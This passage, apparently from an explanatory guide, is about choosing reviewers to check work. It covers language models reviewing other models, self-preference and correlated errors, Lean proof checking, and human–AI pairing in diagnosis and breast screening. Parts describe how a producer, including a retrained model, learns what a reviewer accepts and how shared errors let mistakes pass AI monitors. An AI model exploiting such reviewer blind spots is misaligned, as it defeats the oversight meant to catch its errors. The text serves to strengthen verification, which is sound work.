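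The main drawback is that the organisation can't freely use what the held-back reviewer finds. If it sends every objection back to the producer, or keeps retraining a model until the objections stop, the producer will learn what this reviewer accepts too, and the reviewer's miss rate will start to rise. This conflicts with the rapid feedback that software developers want from a review. A reasonable compromise is to let the everyday reviewer give detailed feedback and use the held-back one only on a sample, to decide whether to release the work. The sample can be modest. With Gujarat's 20% rate of back-checks, someone who files ten false readings has an 89% chance that a back-checker will re-measure at least one of them.

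### Rotating reviewers

Rotation gives a producer less time to learn a reviewer's habits or become friends with the reviewer. By itself, it does little to reduce the reviewer's financial incentive to please the producer. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant also chose and paid the next firm, and false reports were common.

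Rotation also takes time, because each new reviewer has to learn the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who need time to understand a client's books, might stay for longer than a year. Three former heads of the SEC, the US financial regulator, spoke in favour of compulsory auditor rotation when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the law did not include it.

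A producer that learns from several reviewers in turn will keep the errors they all accept. If two reviewers alternate, an error that one accepts 80% of the time and the other 5% of the time is approved in 42.5% of cases. That is less than half as often as correct work, so the producer will gradually drop the error. An error that both accept 80% of the time is approved almost as often as correct work, so the producer has little reason to drop it. Rotating among people with the same training, or among near-identical language models, therefore costs money without removing the producer's best-hidden errors.

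Whichever remedy an organisation chooses, it should limit resubmissions and record how many attempts each approval took. It should also remeasure the reviewer's miss rate on the producer's recent work, because a rate measured before the producer learned what the reviewer accepts can be badly out of date. In the example, the organisation would use a different method to look for errors in the 733 pieces the reviewer has just accepted, instead of planting obvious errors that the producer no longer makes.

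## Choosing a language model to check another

A language model can review another model's work quickly and cheaply, so the main decision is which reviewer to use. The reviewer can be the same model in a new session, another model from the same developer, or a different developer's model, which may be stronger or weaker than the producer. For some work, a program can check a proof or run code instead.

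### Verifier gain

Many systems let a producer keep answering a question until a reviewer accepts one of the answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure how much a reviewer improves such a system:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all the producer's answers that are correct

The reviewer from the last section accepted 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. With a producer who was right half the time, 82% of the accepted work was correct, a gain of 32 points. The gain was 23 points with a producer who was right one time in ten, and would be only about eight points with one who was right nine times in ten. So a high gain can mean that the reviewer is good or that the producer left a lot of room for improvement.

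The study covers 37 models, but its main comparison uses the 21 that had been through their developers' later stages of training. These models checked their own and each other's answers to nine sets of questions, which ranged from school arithmetic to Sudoku. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked a sibling's, and largest when it checked another family's. (Lu and colleagues treat Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families although Alibaba developed both, so "another family" doesn't always mean another developer.)

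Models that reason at length before answering gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check while they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The later training that made the Qwen models better at answering questions also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

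### The same model in a new session

A new session removes the earlier conversation, including any bad reasoning in it, but the reviewer is still the same model. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. All six then judged every wrong answer in a new session, without being told which model had produced it.

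Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was and how readily reviewers accepted each producer's errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

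Blind review rarely corrected a model's errors. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it was right 8% of the time. In 76% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it.

Asking a narrower question worked better. If the new answer differed from the original, the model turned the difference into a question about the image, such as which side a growth is on. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer, and a last step matched its observation to one of the two. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from over 70% to about 40%. However, the published averages imply that the method also adds many false alarms, since acceptance of correct answers fell from about 84% to 62%.

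Self-checking can still be informative. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested it on school science questions, among others. The results imply that a small Qwen model's self-check would score a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 89% of the time. It may do this partly by telling hard questions from easy ones, which would make it useful for deciding which answers to send to another reviewer.

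Repeating the question and trusting a stable answer is riskier. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a small exploratory test in which three Claude models each answered 48 difficult science questions ten times. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, was the most consistent but not the most accurate. At least eight of its ten answers agreed on 88% of the questions.

### Shared error and favouritism

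A model may accept its own error because it makes the same mistake again when it checks the work. With this kind of shared error, it would accept the same answer from anyone. Or the model may favour answers that resemble its own. If so, it might have caught the mistake in another model's work. Disguising the producer's style could help with favouritism but not with shared error.

Recent models rate their own work more highly than other models do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. Showing the names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding them does not remove it.

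This experiment measures which answers a model prefers, not which errors it misses, and the result could also arise because the model applies the same opinions when writing and judging. For example, a model that treats a particular side effect as important will mention it in its own answer and prefer other answers that mention it.

Some apparent favouritism by models towards their own answers is bad judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that gets a question wrong may also be poor at judging answers to it. They measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, a small Llama model chose its own wrong answers about 34% of the time and other models' wrong answers even more often. About half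 of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance under this comparison. Most of the models tested were small or fairly old.

Bad judging is as harmful as favouritism to someone who only wants to catch errors, but which one is present affects the choice of a replacement. If the problem is bad judging, an equally able model from another developer may be just as bad at judging the same hard questions.

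Jin and colleagues also tried to separate the two causes, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, while the gap for right answers was 10.5 points. A uniform preference for one's own work can't explain the difference of about seven points between these gaps, though no single model showed a clear difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Even the 10.5-point gap could arise without favouritism. A model that answered each question again and accepted only answers that matched its new one would accept its own right answers, but it would reject other models' right answers to questions it gets wrong.

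The same ambiguity affects a well-known result about judges and similar models. In the study by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged answers from 39 models to about 8,700 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

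All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like their own. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared errors alone would produce it, because a judge will mark as correct any mistakes it also makes. Either way, barring a model from judging itself is not enough, since other models can share its errors.

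### Siblings and other developers

Suppose a reviewer checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. It misses an error only if it makes the same one, so:

miss rate = chance that the reviewer is wrong when the producer is wrong × chance that their wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on one leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. For 71 models on another, with four options per question, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

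The study also estimates what makes a pair of models match more often, holding the other recorded features constant:

| Feature of the pair | 349 models | 71 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not recorded |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Among the 349 models, pairing models that share neither a developer nor an architecture lowers the rate by about 14 points. Among the 71, which include many commercial models, changing the developer lowers it by only two points, and accuracy matters about six times as much. Such differences may explain why studies disagree about how much changing model family helps.

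Related models also tend to favour each other's outputs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text, and found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

Two models released under different developers' names can make almost the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and their wrong answers matched 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A short test on questions with known answers would reveal such shared errors.

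Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, using a different collection of models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend, though mistakes in the answer key could explain some of it. Both studies used models from about 2024, so their exact figures may not apply to current ones.

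### Why strong models can be alike and still help

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues. If accurate models from different developers make the same mistakes, a strong model should be a poor reviewer of models from another family, yet the gains were largest with this pairing.

Most of the conflict comes from how the studies paired reviewers with producers. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. Lu and colleagues averaged each reviewer's gain across all producers from other model families, and for a strong reviewer most of those producers were weaker. Invented figures for 1,000 questions show how much this difference in accuracy matters. Weak models answer 600 correctly and strong models answer 940, and each reviewer answers every question itself and accepts only matching answers.

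| Producer | Reviewer | Producer's errors | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Miss rate | Verifier gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak, another developer | 400 | 200 | 100 | 25% | 20 points |
| Strong | Strong, another developer | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50% | 2.8 points |
| Strong | The same model | 60 | 57 | 54 | 90% | 0.6 points |
| Weak | Strong, another developer | 400 | 50 | 30 | 7.5% | 35 points |

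The strong pair's wrong answers match 75% of the time and the weak pair's only 50%, so the more accurate models make more similar errors. The strong reviewer still gains far more from checking another developer's weak model than from checking itself, but most of that advantage comes from the weaker producer. A fair test of changing developers keeps the producer fixed. Here, switching to another developer's reviewer raises the gain only from 0.6 to 2.8 points, but it cuts the errors that get through from 54 to 30.

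Lu and colleagues have some evidence that similarity between reviewer and producer itself matters. Reviewers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from producers whose solutions were worded more like their own, and this share doesn't depend directly on how many errors the producer makes. But models that word their solutions similarly may also be similar in ability, and a producer as able as its reviewer probably makes errors that are harder to spot.

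### A new session against another developer's model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) keeps the producer fixed and uses stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Claude then reviewed the work in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
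| --- | --- |
| One by Claude | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |

One Claude review found 56 errors. A second Claude review found only eight more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation between their misses (phi) of about 0.31. One review by each found 85 errors in total, compared with the roughly 96 they would have found if their misses had been unrelated.

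It is less clear that the benefit came from using a different developer's model. Of the 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, and one review by each model found 82. That difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been better at this task. Claude's other two reviews found only 37 and 29 errors, so a second Claude review had less to add.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A program matched each review against error descriptions written in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English, so Claude may not have received credit for every error it found. According to Song's logs, Claude had planted the errors itself, so the experiment doesn't show how often it overlooks mistakes it makes unknowingly, which is the main worry about self-checking.

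The better reviewer depended on the type of work. Song scored reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are right. With the same instructions, Claude scored higher on code (40.7% to GPT-5.4's 29.8%), while GPT-5.4 scored higher on tutorials (40.7% to Claude's 24.5%). Someone with both kinds of work might reasonably use a different reviewer for each.

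Claude did not review its own work detectably better in a new session than in the conversation where it had written it. A second review in that conversation produced clearly worse results than a review in a new session.

The outside models also raised false alarms. An unvalidated keyword search of 1,995 false alarms found 136 that wrongly treated some tool or feature as non-existent. A reviewer that lacks information about recent software is likely to make this mistake, so supplying the documentation may help.

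### Stronger and weaker reviewers

A different reviewer is not much use if it can't follow the work. For Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all since overtaken, had written the solutions. The researchers then tested 29 models as reviewers, and the balanced scores they report imply these rates:

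| Reviewer | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 2% |

Weak reviewers failed by accepting almost everything. They raised few false alarms, so they could look reliable to someone who only heard about objections. Size was a poor guide to how well a model reviewed, since gpt-oss-20B caught far more errors than the much larger Llama model. Letting a reviewer reason longer helped, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick reviews by gpt-oss-20B made little difference.

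A strong producer also makes a reviewer's job harder. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini each caught the smallest share in Gemini's, so Gemini's low rate on its own work may reflect subtle errors rather than a particular difficulty in checking itself. Among these models, which one produced the solution seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the reviewer was checking its own work.

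A weaker reviewer might still catch an occasional error that a stronger one misses, though its approval would be worth little. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. These strong models got 42% of the questions right that the weaker model had answered correctly and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers, so they had learned something useful from the weaker models.

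In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20–24% of the planted errors in an average review, compared with 27% for Claude in a new session and 38–40% for GPT-5.4. When the producer is strong, a sensible approach is to find reviewers that can catch the errors it makes, then choose the one whose misses overlap least with those errors. If every outside model is much weaker than the producer, the producer itself in a new session may be the better reviewer.

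### Proof checkers and program execution

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to determine whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a set of short conditions holds. Finding values that work can take a very long time, but checking them only requires substituting them into the conditions. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from using a verifier on 3-SAT, Sudoku and mathematics than on questions of fact, where a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the producer.

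When a check is a fixed calculation, a program can do it without a language model. Lean, a proof checker, requires a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows by fixed logical rules. It wasn't trained on the text the producer learned from, and how persuasive a step sounds doesn't affect the result. Unless Lean itself has a fault, it catches every invalid step.

The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was a long-standing assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lean had checked the proof, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). People can therefore know that the formal proof is valid without trusting the model's reasoning or a second model's opinion of it.

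Lean verifies the formal statement, however, and somebody still has to confirm that it matches the intended meaning. Refuting the hypothesis requires showing that for every positive number *d*, however small, some method solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in about 2^(*dn*) steps. If a careless translation required this for only a single value of *d* below 1, Lean would accept a proof based on methods that mathematicians have known for decades. A reader must also check the definitions, including what counts as a step, and confirm that the proof doesn't rely on assumptions that themselves need to be proved.

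Lean therefore catches invalid steps but not wrong translations of the claim. Suppose a set of formal proofs contains 90 invalid steps and 10 wrong translations. A language model that misses 30% of each kind leaves 30 errors. Lean leaves only the 10 wrong translations, but running it again would not catch any of them. If the language model then compares each formal statement with the original claim and misses 30% of the wrong translations, three remain. So the reader's time is best spent checking the statement and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

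Running a program is a weaker check, because it shows only how the program behaves on the inputs someone tried. The producer's misunderstandings don't affect how the computer runs the program, but they may be built into the tests. A coding agent that makes the circle mistake described earlier, for example, will probably write tests that expect the same wrong answer. The tests should come from someone else who works from the original requirements, or from real cases with known results. Comparing only final answers can also miss errors, since a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

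The same precaution works for formal proofs. A second person or model can translate the claim into Lean without seeing the first translation, and Lean can then check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. If no such proof can be found, someone should look for a difference in meaning. Even if the versions are equivalent, both translators may have misread the claim in the same way, so the person who made the claim should also read the formal version.

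## Pairing a person with a machine

A person who reads the formal version of a claim can catch a mistranslation that every model has missed, but only if people and models make different mistakes. There is reason to expect this, since they learn in very different ways and programs don't get tired. The evidence mostly supports it, although in image recognition the difference seems smaller than it was a few years ago. Organisations also often lose the benefit by combining the person's and the model's verdicts poorly.

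### What people and machines get wrong in pictures

Researchers have compared people and machines most thoroughly on image recognition, where both can label the same pictures. *Beyond accuracy*, the 2020 paper that introduced error consistency, used pictures that combined one object's shape with another object's texture. Error consistency, measured by kappa, was 0.33 between two people but only about 0.07 between a person and a standard image-recognition network. It was 0.71 between two networks of quite different design. A person would therefore be a much more independent check on one of these networks than another network would be.

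The gap has since narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus, 2021) found that models trained on ten to a thousand times as many images often made errors more like people's. Models have also caught up in accuracy. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested pictures distorted in six unusual ways, the best models matched or outperformed the best people.

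Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked 20 models and 153 people questions about pictures. The most human-like models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the people's majority answer, while one person reached 0.63 with the majority of the others. We can't treat the rise from 0.07 to 0.4 as a trend, because the tasks differ and a majority answer contains less random error than one person's. Still, people's errors seem to overlap more with other people's than with models', though models' errors are no longer almost unrelated to people's.

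In the same study, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited viewing time. For the stronger models, about three-quarters of these came from three sets of questions that make up only 30% of the total. Many of these questions depend on small details in large pictures, and people couldn't zoom in, so a magnifying tool might remove much of the machine's advantage.

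People corrected the models less often than one might hope. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. On each of the other 516, at least three of those models were right, so a different model might have corrected any error as well as a person could.

### How much a mixed pair can gain

Low overlap is useful only if both members of the pair are accurate enough. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much accuracy and overlap each matter. In their model, each judge, human or machine, scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. The right answer scores higher on average, but random noise sometimes puts a wrong answer on top. The correlation *ρ* measures how far the two judges' scores rise and fall together once the truth is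 fixed, so it is zero if the judges are conditionally independent.

With two possible answers, we can turn each judge's accuracy into a strength, the number of standard deviations by which the right answer typically beats the wrong one. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a strength of 0.84. If the person's strength is *h* and the machine's is *m*, and someone combines their scores in the best possible way, then:

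strength of the pair = √[(*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlations from 28,997 judgments by 145 people, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, and from the judgments of five image-recognition networks on the same task. The correlation was roughly 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two different machines.

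Suppose a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time. If their scores have a correlation of 0.33, the formula gives the pair a strength of 1.03, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84.9%. Two such people would reach only 82.5%, because their scores are more strongly correlated. Adding the machine to one person therefore removes 49 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 25 for adding a second person.

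The advantage disappears if the machine is much worse or much better than the person. In this table, each person is right 80% of the time:

| Accuracy of each machine | Two people | One person and one machine | Two machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 82.5% | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| 80% | 82.5% | 84.9% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 91.2% | 91.7% |

At these correlations, the mixed pair is the best of the three only if the machine's accuracy is about 75% to 88%. If the person's and the machine's scores were unrelated, the range would widen to 66% to 98%. Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow range in their data. As machines overtake people at a task, a person will add less to a pair unless the person's errors are very different from the machine's.

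The formula also assumes that both judges report how sure they are. If two equally good judges disagree and give only their verdicts, nobody can tell which one to believe. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the researchers combined only their verdicts, and 72.2% when they also used both judges' confidence. Asking a reviewer for a confidence rating is therefore a low-effort way to improve accuracy.

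### Doctors and language models

Diagnosis is closer to most reviewers' work than labelling pictures, because the possible answers aren't listed in advance. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written descriptions of patients, with about 40,000 diagnoses from doctors. They gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Doctors and models could each list several diagnoses in order of likelihood.

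The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and a typical doctor did so in 49%. When this model missed the diagnosis, a doctor listed it about 30% of the time, so even a less accurate doctor could supply some of the diagnoses the model missed. But going by the published figures, both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, more than the 17% expected if their misses had been unrelated.

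The doctors' wrong answers also differed from the models'. When two models both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one more often than a doctor and a model did. Different errors help when several judges vote, because no single wrong answer is likely to collect as many votes as the right one. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors improved accuracy more than adding another doctor. Pairing a model with one doctor improved accuracy for every model, although most of the models were better than the average doctor.

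Zöller and colleagues formed these groups on a computer from answers that people and models had given separately. The study therefore shows what an organisation could gain from separate judgments, but not what happens when a doctor reads the model's answer first. Its models are also several generations old. A newer model will probably miss fewer diagnoses, and the ones it misses may be harder for doctors too.

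### Showing people the machine's verdict

Usually a machine gives advice and a person then decides. The pair has to do better than the person alone and better than the machine alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people advised by a machine that outperforms them can beat unaided people simply by always following the advice. It is harder for the pair to beat the machine alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help tend to do better than people without it, but often worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

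Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement with one in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's verdict, settles any disagreement. They used ten data sets, including skin cancer diagnoses, judgments of fake videos and predictions of rearrest. Separate judging was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

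The two arrangements differed in what happened after a disagreement:

| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI was right: final decision also right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final decision right | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. This is almost the opposite of the anchoring described earlier, where reviewers stayed too close to an answer they had seen before judging. In these data the AI was right in most disagreements, so people who kept their own view lost much of what the AI could add.

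However, separate judging was worse at catching the AI's own errors. In 1,000 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the first person about 210 times and wrongly disagreed about 130 times. Having a second person decide, rather than showing the first person the AI's advice and letting them decide, means accepting about 78 more of the AI's right answers but also about 43 more of its wrong ones. Letting the first person decide is therefore better if accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be the case for someone whose main purpose is to oversee an AI.

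The second person let so many errors through because the AI's errors were often ones that people also make. Based on the figures, the first person and the AI were wrong together in about 10% of cases, compared with about 7% if their errors had been unrelated. Separate judging also takes more work, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on a task where people were barely better than chance.

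Even when a person and a machine judge separately, combining their judgments usually isn't more accurate than using the machine alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to six datasets. In five of them, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, after allowing for accuracy. The mixed procedure beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the machine alone was more accurate than the mixed procedure. An organisation might keep a person involved because the law requires it or because someone must be accountable, but in these cases doing so would have reduced accuracy.

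A group of people and a machine with similar accuracy can outperform a stronger machine. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, combined radiologists' verdicts on knee scans with a machine's. The radiologists were right about 81% of the time and the machine 82%. Majority votes of two radiologists and this machine were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a stronger machine alone.

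That gain in accuracy came with a large increase in misses. The majority votes missed 17% of the scans with a lesion, while the stronger machine missed only 5%. The votes were more accurate overall because they raised far fewer false alarms. When the researchers instead called a scan abnormal if either a radiologist or the weaker machine did, the misses fell to 5%, but 30% of the normal scans became false alarms. Anyone who pairs a person with a machine should therefore decide beforehand which kind of error the person is meant to reduce.

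### An AI as the first reader of mammograms

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists respond to an AI's findings. A commercial AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious places on the mammograms of 220 women. One of four other radiologists then saw the marks and could accept or dismiss them, or add new ones. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of cancer-free breasts cleared.

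| First reader | Sensitivity of first reader | Final sensitivity | Specificity of first reader | Final specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

The AI found almost as many cancers as the radiologists but raised many more false alarms. The second readers removed many of these, but they added only 1.6 points of sensitivity after the AI, compared with 6.4 points after another radiologist. If an AI misses different cancers from a radiologist, one would expect second readers to add more after the AI.

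Several explanations are possible. The second readers may have focused on dismissing false marks, or the AI may have missed cancers that are hard for anyone to see. Across all the readings, second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that first readers had marked correctly, while recovering 20 of the 52 that first readers had missed. The study can't separate these explanations because every second reader judged with the marks visible.

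The second readers did not simply defer to the machine. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI rather than a person, mainly because radiologists dismissed the AI's false alarms. Radiologists also corrected errors more often when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person (19.1% against 13.6%).

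The sample limits how far these figures apply to ordinary screening. The 220 women had 95 cancers, whereas about six in 1,000 screened women would normally have one. Readers who find cancer so often may become quicker to suspect it. After adjusting the results to a normal cancer rate, Sossavi and colleagues estimated that 208 in 1,000 women would be recalled for more tests after an AI first reading and 168 after a human one. Both rates are far above the few per cent usual in European screening programmes. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the AI's maker.

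### The Swedish screening trial

A much larger study, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, gave a better result for AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

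This is strong evidence that the Swedish system works, but the trial was not designed to show whether the AI and the radiologists miss different cancers. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it, and marked suspicious places for them to examine. The improvement could have come from the AI noticing what people overlook, from radiologists giving more attention to the riskiest scans, or both. A radiologist who had seen the score and the marks was also no longer judging independently.

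To measure the overlap, researchers would need to have the AI and the radiologists read the same scans separately, then count the cancers both missed. To find out whether the marks help, they could show the marks to only half of the radiologists. A hospital that wants better screening can copy the whole system without knowing either answer, but it needs both if it plans to change part of the system, for example by using the AI as a separate second reader.

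The trial also leaves some doubt about how many harmful misses the AI prevented. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, which could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, this implies that screening found about 29% more cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm.

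### Reviewers who consult the producer's model

A human reviewer adds less to a check if the reviewer's opinion comes from the same model that the producer used. This can easily happen in scientific peer review, since authors and reviewers can use the same few products. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, estimated that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference were written entirely by AI.

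These figures are estimates of who wrote the words. A reviewer may have found the problems alone and asked a model only to tidy the prose, so the judgment would still be the reviewer's own. The estimates also don't identify which model each paper's authors used, so they can't be used to calculate how often authors and reviewers relied on the same one.

When they do, the effect on a check could be large. An author who asks a model to look for mistakes will correct the ones it finds, so the mistakes left in the paper are mostly ones the model tends to miss. In Song's experiment, described earlier, a second Claude review found 9% of the errors that the first had missed, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 31%.

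Suppose those rates applied to a scientific paper, and that a reviewer working alone finds 30% of the errors, about as many as the *BMJ*'s reviewers found. If the reviewer's own misses are unrelated to the models':

| How the reviewer works | Remaining errors found |
| --- | --- |
| Asks the author's model and reads no further | 9% |
| Reads the paper alone | 30% |
| Reads the paper, then asks the author's model | 36% |
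| Reads the paper, then asks a different developer's model | 52% |

The real figures will differ, since Song's errors were in code, tutorials and scripts, but the ranking will probably hold, with the greatest loss coming from a reviewer who stops reading.

Sharing a tool doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who all used the same AI during the task made fewer errors in common than people without it, and gained more from a majority vote. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, that pooling family doctors' separate diagnoses still helped when they had all used the same software. The software listed possible illnesses for the doctor to choose from, and was not a language model.

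These results are compatible with the worry about peer review. If many people make the same mistake and a machine doesn't, giving all of them the machine removes the shared mistake and leaves their individual lapses. In the diagnosis studies, people used the tool to produce the diagnoses, and nobody had already used it to remove the errors it could find. When an author has already used a model to remove such errors from a paper, a reviewer who uses the same model will mostly repeat the author's check.

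A journal could ask authors which models they used to check their work and tell the reviewers. If the journal allows reviewers to use models too, a reviewer could write down an independent assessment first, then ask a model from a different developer than the authors' for specific passages to examine instead of a recommendation. If two reviewers raise the same objection, or neither raises one, the editor should find out whether they used the same model before treating their agreement as two separate opinions.

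## Deciding how many reviewers to use

Two reviewers who share a source of error can be little better than one, and the problem grows as the panel gets larger. Each extra reviewer usually costs as much as the last but contributes less, and some make the decision worse.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for large panels is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, each has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 84% on a panel of five, and 90% on a panel of nine.

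Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that shared evidence or even an overheated jury room can break the independence condition. They describe an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Most jurors will get this case wrong, and a larger jury is even more likely to convict.

We can restore independence by holding the particular case fixed, as the difficulty function does for errors. But then the other condition fails, because in a misleading case each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose reviewers are always right on the easy half of items and right 40% of the time on the hard half. One reviewer is right 70% of the time overall, a majority vote of three 68%, and a majority vote of nine 63%. As more reviewers are added, accuracy falls towards 50%, because a very large panel gets almost every hard item wrong.

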